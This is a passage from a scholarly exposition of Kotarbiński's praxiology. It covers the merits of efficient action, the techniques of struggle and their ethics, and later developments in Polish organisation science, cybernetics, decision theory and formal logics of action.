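An action is simple if it is not needlessly complex. For example, to find one and a half times a third of 100, one can divide 100 by 3, halve the answer and add the two results, or notice that one and a half thirds make a half and halve 100. The simpler way is usually also more economical, but Kotarbiński treats simplicity and economy as separate merits.

The sureness of a means is the probability that it will lead to the goal in a given situation. If people have used it *n′* times and it has worked *n* times, its sureness is measured as *n*/*n′*. A sleeping pill is fairly sure to work for a healthy adult, whereas a lottery ticket is unlikely to solve money troubles. A person's confidence is distinct from the sureness of the means. It often improves performance, as with a good driver, but it can be mistaken, and Kotarbiński gives the example of the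 Nazi invaders, who were certain of victory.

Rationality also has two senses. An action is objectively rational if it fits the facts, and methodologically rational if it fits what the agent has good reason to believe. A traveller who plans a journey from the official timetable and fails to reach his destination because of a misprint has made a practical error, but his action was methodologically rational. Kotarbiński thinks nobody may reproach him for the error, though one can sometimes reproach people for not having learned more. An action can also succeed without being methodologically rational. An amateur general in antiquity quickly captured an island that others had besieged in vain, because the defenders were unprepared for such an implausible attack, but he deserves no credit for his success.

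Caution and boldness are merits only in some circumstances. Caution is more justified when more is at stake and the probability of losing it is higher. Kotarbiński uses the example of a chess champion who sacrifices a piece to explain why people praise boldness even though it seems to be the opposite of sureness. The sacrifice would weaken an ordinary player, but it is nearly sure to work for a player who has the decisive reply ready.

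The list also includes energy, reliability, creativity and dexterity, the skill that comes with practice. A skilled barber, for example, shaves with a few broad strokes, while a beginner makes many small ones. Speed is only part of dexterity, since playing a slow movement faster doesn't improve a violinist's performance.

Kotarbiński then distinguishes three senses of *sprawność*. It can mean any practical merit, dexterity in particular, or, in the "synthetic" sense, all the merits taken together. In the synthetic sense, an action is more efficient the more of the merits it has and the higher their degree. This definition ranks one action above another when it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. When one action is more precise and the other more economical, ranking them requires weights that Kotarbiński doesn't supply, so the difficulty with Anna and Jan recurs on a larger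 scale.

### Recommendations for any action

Kotarbiński's recommendations are mostly ways of increasing one or more of these merits. One is to intervene as little as possible. In *Chapitre XI. Instrumentalisation des actions*, he describes a frontier station where trains were shunting. On one side of the border, a guard had to stop passengers from using the only level crossing at the wrong moment, while on the other side an underpass kept them safe without a guard. Kotarbiński calls this a striking case of economy. By his own definitions, however, the underpass saves supervision but requires more construction, so whether it is more economical overall depends on how long the station remains in use.

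The underpass is also an example of using tools and equipment. A pair of compasses lets almost anyone draw a regular circle, which is hard to do freehand, and Kotarbiński credits Francis Bacon with the observation that tools level out differences in talent. But tools need care, and they make people dependent on small parts. An inflatable travel cushion is useless once its stopper has rolled away, so it is better to tie the stopper on. Old skills may also disappear. Kotarbiński's examples are shaving with a cut-throat razor and listening to the lungs, which doctors forget how to do when they examine them by X-ray.

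Preparation makes later acts possible or easier. *Chapitre XII. Principes de la coopération* gives the example of an experienced driver who takes a spare wheel. More reserves are better in principle, but they take up space and may deprive others of something scarce, such as fuel. What to prepare depends on how badly the whole would work without a part and how hard the part would be to replace. A car can run without headlights but not without fuel. Yet if there are filling stations on the way and nowhere to replace a lamp, a driver may sensibly check the headlights before a journey and not carry fuel for the whole trip.

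Integration means combining partial actions so that they serve a common goal. For example, a good pen will not write if its owner forgot to fill it with ink. One should also leave out anything superfluous and make sure that the parts help, or at least do not hinder, each other. Ideally, one action serves several goals. In a fable Kotarbiński retells, a dying father tells his sons that treasure is buried in the garden. They dig up the whole garden looking for it, and so prepare the soil for a good crop.

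When people work together, integration depends on dividing the labour and passing on information. Specialists generally do their work better, but Kotarbiński doubts that narrower specialisation is always an improvement. A postal worker told him that employees became irritable and depressed after several months of sorting letters. They thought they would do every job better if they changed tasks about every two months. Collective plans adapt slowly because every change requires reports and new instructions. A plan should therefore leave details to the people who carry it out. A learned society, for example, should settle its general aims and total budget without fixing each piece of research in advance.

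### Techniques of struggle

In *Chapitre XIII. Les techniques du combat*, Kotarbiński proposes the name "agonology" for the study of techniques specific to negative cooperation, in which people hinder one another. The only earlier general work he knows on the subject is *Kampf* (1907) by the chess master Emanuel Lasker. Struggle interests him because opponents create difficulties for each other and so force each other to find better methods.

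Threatening an action is often more economical than carrying it out. Threatening to bomb a target takes far fewer resources than bombing it, and one can threaten several targets at once. A state can put pressure on its neighbour by massing troops at the border. It uses fewer resources if it only moves them to where they could mass quickly, and fewer still if it adapts civilian factories so that they could switch to making arms. Even a false threat may work, as when someone drives off an intruder with a blank-firing pistol. But a threat saves resources only if the opponent believes it and gives way. Otherwise, the person making it must either act after all or back down, so a threat may be economical without being very reliable.

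Kotarbiński also advises attacking the part that controls the rest of an opponent. David's stone left Goliath helpless because it hit his forehead; breaking a tooth would not have done so. In a debate, this means attacking the principles that support the opponent's other claims. Since the opponent can do the same, one should protect one's own controlling parts and have replacements ready. Centralisation sometimes makes an organisation more efficient, but it also makes it easier to paralyse, and Kotarbiński offers no general rule for how far it should go.

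### Are the maxims banal?

Some of the techniques also conflict. Kotarbiński recommends creating a *fait accompli*, for example by occupying disputed ground before the opponent arrives, because holding a position generally takes less effort than taking one. He also recommends delay, as practised by the Roman general Fabius, who put off a decisive battle while Hannibal's army wasted away. To be useful, the theory must therefore provide some way to decide when to act early and when to wait.

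Kotarbiński raises the objection himself in *Chapitre I. Les objectifs de la praxéologie*, where he wonders whether the theory remained undeveloped because it has only generalities to offer. He answers by comparing praxiology with grammar. Descriptive grammar is also obvious to competent speakers, but it organizes their intuitive knowledge into a system of concepts, which indirectly helps people express themselves better. Praxiology might do the same for practical experience.

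This reply works best for the vocabulary. Distinguishing thrift from productivity, or a practical error from an irrational act, is useful even if each distinction seems obvious once drawn. Zielinska makes the comparison with grammar the title of her study, and Kotarbiński's early criticism of Mill and Spencer supports reading him this way. But he ranked norms above description, and a descriptive grammar gives no guidance on what to say. Later praxiologists returned to the problem. Sułek (2022), in *O ludzkim działaniu ze stanowiska nowej prakseologii*, identifies classical praxiology with the search for principles of efficient action that hold in different fields, and makes the status of such principles central to his proposal for a new praxiology.

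The norms become more informative when Kotarbiński states the conditions under which they apply. Delay helps, he says, if the opponent's forces are shrinking faster than one's own, or if one's own started weaker but are growing. A chess player who is a pawn ahead should exchange pieces before attacking, because the extra pawn matters more when few pieces are left. This advice could be wrong, and one could test it against records of games. Maxims without such conditions can still be criticized as banal.

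### Efficient wrongdoing

A crime can be efficient by Kotarbiński's definitions. A burglar can be precise, thrifty and cautious, and Kotarbiński's example of a completely sure means is the blade of a guillotine. He accepts this consequence, writing that what is good from the praxiological point of view may deserve moral condemnation. He also describes techniques of struggle without recommending all of them.

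Kotarbiński still feels some responsibility for teaching these techniques, since they also serve aggression and blackmail. He argues that people can use any technique honestly or dishonestly, and that honest people need to know what to expect from a dishonest opponent. He hypothesizes that honest people will gain more from this knowledge than they will lose through its abuse, but he gives no evidence, and the balance could differ from one technique to another.

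Restraint is sometimes more efficient than destruction. Kotarbiński remembers a well in the Romanian city of Jassy with an inscription asking any enemy who took the city not to destroy it, since the water would be for him too. Opponents often share some goals, and destroying what both need is counter-effective for both. He hopes people will pay more attention to such common interests. But this argument gives a conqueror a reason to spare the well only as long as he wants the water, and it gives him no reason to spare people whose survival is of no use to him.

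Kotarbiński also separates efficiency from ethics when he discusses workers. Whether someone finds fulfilment in a job matters to the praxiologist only because people who work solely under compulsion tend to do the minimum. Kotarbiński therefore has a praxiological reason to make work less unpleasant, but that reason would disappear if misery made people more productive. Any objection to the misery would then have to come from ethics.

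Gasparski later added the requirement that an action be ethical, which Kotarbiński never stated explicitly. The requirement makes good sense as a condition on what people should do, since a well-executed burglary is still wrong. But if being ethical were part of efficiency itself, we could not call the burglary well executed. Because Kotarbiński separates efficiency from ethics, we can call it both well executed and wrong, and we can also criticise people for using bad methods in a good cause.

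## Use in organisation science, cybernetics and formal theories of action

In 1958, three years after the treatise appeared, the Polish Academy of Sciences set up a research unit, proposed by Kotarbiński, on the general problems of organising work. It later became the Academy's Department of Praxiology. Its first head was Jan Zieleniewski, who had combined research with practical management before the war. His successor, Witold Kieżun, recounts the unit's history in *Prakseologiczna teoria organizacji i zarządzania* (Kieżun, 2003). The members were to develop the general theory and derive from it a narrower, practical theory of organisation and management. The political thaw of 1956 made this possible. Until then, officials had rejected the whole subject because of its American, capitalist origins.

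### Organisation science

Zieleniewski noticed that the treatise, despite its chapter on collective action, is mostly about acts with a single agent. He wanted a theory of teams, and began by distinguishing organised wholes from unorganised ones. Basing his definition on one of Kotarbiński's, he called a thing or a series of events organised if its parts jointly contribute to the success of the whole. An orchestra is organised in this sense, unlike a crowd at a bus stop.

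The definition combines positive cooperation with the treatise's advice to integrate partial actions. Positive cooperation alone does not satisfy it, because two people can help each other without belonging to a whole that succeeds or fails. He also thought that parts must be in contact with one another to contribute jointly, and offered to add this to the definition for anyone who doubted it.

Zieleniewski also gave practical advice a standard form, which Kieżun quotes. In a slightly shortened version it runs:

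- If agent *p* behaves in way *z* in circumstances *o*, then by known regularities this will bring about state *s* of thing *r*.
- So if you are *p*, are in circumstances *o* and want *r* to be in state *s*, behave in way *z*.

Kotarbiński's story about the bored postal workers fits this form. If the head of a sorting office (*p*), whose staff have sorted letters for months (*o*), rotates their tasks every two months (*z*), the staff (*r*) will be less irritable (*s*). The first sentence is a testable causal claim, and the second adds only a wish. The right *z* depends on everything else, so Zieleniewski held that a directive is indeterminate until we know the goal and the situation. He therefore offered managers questions to ask themselves instead of a catalogue of solutions.

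Zieleniewski listed five pairs of opposed policies, such as specialising or staying versatile, and delaying or acting first. The second of these examples is the conflict between Fabius's delay and the *fait accompli*. Zieleniewski advised finding a golden mean that suits the conditions. This is a good reply to the complaint that praxiological maxims are banal or contradict each other, but it leaves most of the work to the manager, who still has to determine where the mean lies.

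The school also separated two measures that Kotarbiński had grouped under economy. Both compare the useful result of an action with its costs, but *korzystność* ("profitability") is the difference between them and *ekonomiczność* is the ratio. If one workshop spends 100 złotys making goods worth 200 and another spends 1,000 making goods worth 1,500, the first has the better ratio (2 against 1.5) and the second has the larger surplus (500 against 100). The difference makes sense only when result and cost have the same unit, and Kotarbiński thought they often do not.

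Kieżun studied what goes wrong in organisations. His main concept is autonomisation, which occurs when a unit informally replaces the general goal it is supposed to serve with its own. For example, a purchasing department might care more about the size of its budget than about supplying the factory. In Kotarbiński's terms, its acts are still effective for its own goal but have become neutral or counter-effective for the factory's. Kieżun also described fictitious performance, as when officials opened Warsaw's Central Station in December for a party congress and the arrival of Leonid Brezhnev's train, although the public could not use it until the following May.

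The unit gathered evidence on a scale that Kotarbiński never attempted. Stanisław Kowalewski's research on the efficiency of public administration covered 2,214 administrative units in 1963 and 3,800 in 1965. But Kieżun cites no trial in which offices that followed praxiological advice did better than others. He admits that attempts to apply the theory were unsatisfactory, both under communism and afterwards, and blames a permanent conflict between praxiology and politics. As a former head of the unit, he is hardly neutral, and the advice may have been too general to apply. In 1973 the authorities merged the department into an institute of almost 700 people, which they closed three years later.

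### Cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded it with a book published in 1948. Some of Kotarbiński's remarks resemble it, such as his advice to supervise a self-regulating process without interfering and his interest in the controlling part of a whole. He wrote the treatise during the war, before Wiener's book appeared, so Wiener probably did not influence these remarks. The documented links between praxiology and cybernetics came later, through the work of particular people.

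The economist Oskar Lange was president of the Polish Cybernetic Society. Kowalik reports in *La praxéologie économique d'Oskar Lange* (1966) that Lange considered Kotarbiński's treatise the best and most complete account of praxiology, and regarded cybernetics as an auxiliary to both praxiology and economics. For Lange, the general principle of rational economy was to get the greatest effect from given outlays or a given effect from the smallest outlays. These two forms of the principle correspond to Kotarbiński's productivity and thrift, but economists had long known the principle, so the similarity is not evidence that Lange took it from Kotarbiński.

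Lange used praxiology to correct a mistake made by some economists. They had observed that each further investment tends to yield less than the one before, and took this for a law of technology. Lange answered that entrepreneurs choose the best investments first, so the decline reflects the order of their choices. He compared the economists to a statistician who studies the wives of American millionaires and infers a "biological law" that beauty goes with poverty, when the pattern arises because the millionaires did not marry women who were neither rich nor beautiful.

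The other main link is Marian Mazur, whom Bukała and Gasparski list among Kotarbiński's younger collaborators and credit with connecting praxiology to technology and cybernetics. Kieżun adds that Mazur used Wiener's concepts to model efficiency in information and motivation. Mazur's best-known idea is the autonomous system, which controls itself and counteracts the loss of its ability to do so. It needs parts that take in information and energy, parts that store and process them, and parts that act on the surroundings. An organism is such a system, and a machine could be one too. Although Mazur's collaboration with Kotarbiński is documented, the autonomous system is a concept from control theory, and its definition does not depend on Kotarbiński's account of agency.

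On Kotarbiński's definition, a thermostat is not an agent because it does not want anything, although its control signal resembles a free impulse. When a thermostat closes a circuit and the boiler starts, the closing of the contact is a necessary part of a sufficient condition for the boiler's starting, just as a person's pressure on a switch would be. Both are small changes that release energy from elsewhere. Control theorists are also concerned with feedback, in which the room's temperature acts back on the thermostat, whereas Kotarbiński's definition of an agent covers only how the impulse leads to the event.

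Praxiologists borrowed vocabulary from cybernetics. Kieżun treats an organisation as a "relatively isolated" system with inputs and outputs, a term familiar from Henryk Greniewski, a logician who wrote some of the first Polish introductions to cybernetics. Kieżun also speaks of negative feedback, but he mainly means rules about what one should not do. Such rules are feedback in Wiener's sense only if someone measures the deviations and acts to reduce them. His study of bank directors comes closer to this, since it proposed an index of dysfunctions to help directors regulate their own work. Tadeusz Pszczołowski, another head of the department, later wrote about Kotarbiński's view of general systems theory, so the school was interested in the comparison. The evidence indicates that praxiologists and cyberneticians belonged to the same circle and shared a vocabulary from about 1960, but not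 that they shared a theory.

### Two ways of formalising action

Praxiologists also hoped to put their theory into mathematical form, and from 1960 the department brought in economists, mathematicians and logicians to do this, including Lange, Zdzisław Pawlak and Klemens Szaniawski. Józef Konieczny, a military specialist, made one of the more detailed attempts, which Smolnik (2024) analyses in *Philosophy in Engineering Systems of Action*.

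Konieczny starts from a "chain of action", an ordered triple ⟨*x*, *y*, *z*⟩ of agent, instrument and material. When Jan cracks a nut with a nutcracker, the chain is ⟨Jan, nutcracker, nut⟩. Adding the chain's surroundings gives a subsystem, and adding an aim gives what Konieczny calls an executor of action. He treats the executor as a cybernetic system that turns input events, such as the nut being whole, into output events, such as the nut being cracked. He takes the triple directly from Kotarbiński's elements of action, so the construction combines praxiology with cybernetics.

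Konieczny's definition, however, leaves out much of Kotarbiński's concept of action. An earlier event stands in the relation of action to a later one if some executor has the first among its possible inputs and the second among its possible outputs. Read literally, this relates every possible input of an executor to every possible output. If a nutcracker can take walnuts and hazelnuts, the whole walnut is related to the cracked hazelnut. The definition also does not require that the agent's effort was needed for the result, and that requirement is the core of Kotarbiński's concept of an agent.

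Smolnik suggests that a general approach of this kind can help in discussing artificial intelligence agents. But Konieczny allowed only people and human teams to take the first place in a chain, so in his theory an artificial system could be an instrument or a material but not the agent.

Maria Nowakowska, one of two members whom Bukała and Gasparski list under the formal theory of action, took a different approach in work published from 1973, treating actions as a language. Simple or "atomic" actions are the letters, a sequence of them is a word, and a compound action is a set of words. If *o* stands for opening the door and *d* for letting the dog out, then *od* is the word for doing the first and then the second, *do* is the word for the reverse, and {*od*, *do*} is a compound action that allows either order.

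The definition becomes informative once one says what the letters do. Later logicians interpret each letter as a set of possible moves from one state of the world to another. Suppose there are three states:

1. door closed, dog inside;
2. door open, dog inside;
3. door open, dog outside.

Opening the door leads from state 1 to state 2, and letting the dog out leads from state 2 to state 3. In state 1 Jan can therefore open the door and then let the dog out (*od*), but he cannot do these in the reverse order (*do*). He can also perform the compound action {*od*, *do*}, because he only needs to be able to perform one of its words. This makes precise Kotarbiński's remark that Jan opens the door in order to let the dog out. Opening the door is a preparation because it leads to a state in which Jan can let the dog out.

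Nowakowska, however, counts any set of words as a compound action, even if the actions in them do not affect each other, whereas Kotarbiński required that one act help, hinder or cause another. The bare language also contains no agents, costs or goals. Judging whether Jan performs a word well, and not just whether he can perform it, requires adding some measure of merit.

### Decision theory

Decision theorists do have such a measure. In the standard theory, an agent assigns a probability to each way things might turn out and a number, the utility, to each outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the sum of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

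Suppose Jan is at the station in Skierniewice and has an appointment in Warsaw. He can take a slow train now or wait for an express that may be full. The slow train has a 95% chance of getting him there in time, and he values arriving that way at 8. The express has a 70% chance, and he values arriving that way at 10 because the journey is more comfortable. If he values missing the appointment at 0, the slow train has an expected utility of 7.6 and the express 7. If the express's chance rises to 80%, its expected utility becomes 8 and he should wait.

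Kotarbiński's agent cannot make this calculation. He can say that the slow train is surer but has no rule for trading sureness against comfort, because he has no single scale of value. Lange's work helps to explain why. Kowalik reports that Lange counted the mathematics of programming, which finds the best plan under constraints, as applied praxiology. Programming requires measurable means and a goal that can be achieved to different degrees. A traditional household did not meet these conditions, because it had many needs and no common measure for them. Lange thought that the capitalist firm was the first to meet them fully, since it calculates everything in money and pursues profit alone. He thought a planned socialist economy could then extend the calculation to a whole society, with the largest possible national income as its main goal. On this account Kotarbiński's agent resembles the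 household, and he lacks a single scale partly because much human action lacks one.

Kotarbiński, in turn, describes matters that decision theorists usually take as given. A decision problem starts with a list of available actions. Kotarbiński asks how actions become available, through strength, skill, tools and preparation, and when they stop being available, at the decisive moment. A decision tree can represent all this. Each train is a branching point, the last train is the last point at which "travel" is an option, and buying a ticket opens branches that would otherwise be closed. The tree can also show whether postponing is worth the risk, which Kotarbiński's account does not. But somebody has to draw the tree first, and his concepts are useful for that. The two theories therefore complement each other more than they compete. Within the school, Gasparski and Szaniawski wrote about the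 connection together in 1977, and Bukała and Gasparski also mention work by Tadeusz Tyszka.

### Bratman on plans

Philosophers of action outside Poland mostly ignored praxiology. In *The Virtues and Vices of Kotarbiński's Praxiology*, Makowski blames this on social and cultural barriers and on the theory's ontology. He tries to fix the ontological problem in *Praxiology meets Planning Theory of Intention*, where he compares Kotarbiński's account of plans with that of the American philosopher Michael Bratman.

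For Bratman, plans are made of intentions about the future. Someone who decides in January to go to California in April treats the matter as settled, and can then think about tickets and hotels. Bratman's norms for plans are:

- **consistency**: the intentions should not conflict with each other or with the planner's beliefs;
- **means-end coherence**: the plan should include suitable means;
- **stability**: the planner should not reconsider without good reason;
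- **agglomeration**: it should be possible to combine separate intentions into one larger intention.

As a reist, Kotarbiński could not accept plans as mental states. He defined a plan as an icon, or image, of something intended, such as an architect's drawing. But for someone who believes only in existing things, a drawing of an unbuilt building is an image of nothing. Kotarbiński replied that the drawing shows what the building will be like if our intentions succeed. Makowski points out that this reply reintroduces intentions, and concludes that praxiologists should adopt Bratman's account of what a plan is.

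Makowski also uses Bratman to shorten Kotarbiński's list of a dozen or so virtues of plans. He drops the deadline, for instance, because one can sensibly plan to become a lawyer without fixing a date. He also drops feasibility, because he thinks a plan with suitable means that fits the planner's beliefs should be feasible. Dropping feasibility is a mistake, because a traveller with a misprinted timetable can have a plan that satisfies all of Bratman's norms and still be unable to carry it out. Makowski shows only that the traveller may reasonably expect the plan to work, and Kotarbiński had good reason to distinguish that from the plan actually working.

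Kotarbiński's work corrects Bratman's theory mainly on flexibility. Bratman assumed, for simplicity, that people give up an intention only after reconsidering it, but an airline strike can end a trip to California without any reconsideration. Kotarbiński recommended building alternatives into the plan from the start. If a friend may be in either Sacramento or Los Angeles, one can prepare for both. If the friend could be in any of several cities, one can leave the means open until there is more information. Makowski adds this "plasticity" to Bratman's norms. He also traces Bratman's norm of agglomeration to economy, because going to a concert and seeing a friend on one trip takes fewer resources than making two trips. Kotarbiński had already recommended achieving two goals with one means, and the comparison explains why Bratman's norm is worth following.

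### Logics of means and ends

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed a theory of action that logicians have found easier to formalise. He held that to act is to interfere with the course of nature, by bringing something about or preventing it. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022) builds a logic of means and ends on this basis. In this logic, a type of action is an instrument for a purpose, for a given agent at a given moment, if and only if it has led to that purpose for the agent at least once before and the agent expects it to do so in the near future. An instrument is *excellent* if it has always worked for the agent, and *better* than the alternatives if it has worked more successfully than they have.

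This is close to Kotarbiński's measure of sureness but improves on it. Someone who hits the bullseye with the first dart they ever throw has a success rate of 100%, so Van Berkel and colleagues allow a minimum number of trials to be required before an action counts as a good instrument. They also tie the judgment to a particular agent, since a knife may be a good means of opening parcels for one person but not for another.

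On the other hand, they leave out sequences of actions, and therefore preparation. They rank instruments by success alone, so a method that works slightly more often counts as better even if it costs ten times as much. They also assume that several futures are open at each moment, while Kotarbiński assumed that earlier causes determine everything, including our impulses.

The most complete formal system in this area is for Mises's praxeology, the rival to Kotarbiński's theory. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) state the foundations of Mises's theory in first-order logic. They use five kinds of object (actors, actions, ends, things and times) and six basic relations, such as "actor *a* performs action *α* at time *t*". Their axioms include the rules that an actor performs at most one action at a time and that each actor ranks ends in a strict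 order. They proved the axioms consistent by constructing a model of Robinson Crusoe's island in the proof checker Lean.

From these axioms they derive several of Mises's theorems, such as that choosing has an opportunity cost. They also find that the law of diminishing marginal utility does not follow from the core axioms and needs five further premises. Finding such hidden premises is one of the main benefits of formalisation, and Kotarbiński's theory would gain much from it because it has so many informal maxims.

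But one cannot simply add Kotarbiński's theory to this system. Komendarczyk and colleagues deliberately leave out causes and uncertainty, so the base axioms specify which end an action aims at but not whether it succeeds. The system therefore cannot express effectiveness, the first of Kotarbiński's merits. It also allows only one action at a time, which conflicts with his "chords", because the violinist's two simultaneous acts have to count as one complex action.

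No one seems to have put Kotarbiński's praxiology into a single set of axioms. Konieczny formalised the elements of action and Nowakowska formalised sequences of actions, but neither combined them with the definition of an agent and the practical merits. Anyone who tried would need to include events, times and causal laws among the basic notions, and to order actions in a way that leaves some pairs unranked. They would also have to choose between the two readings of "a sufficient condition" that Kotarbiński's Polish wording allows.
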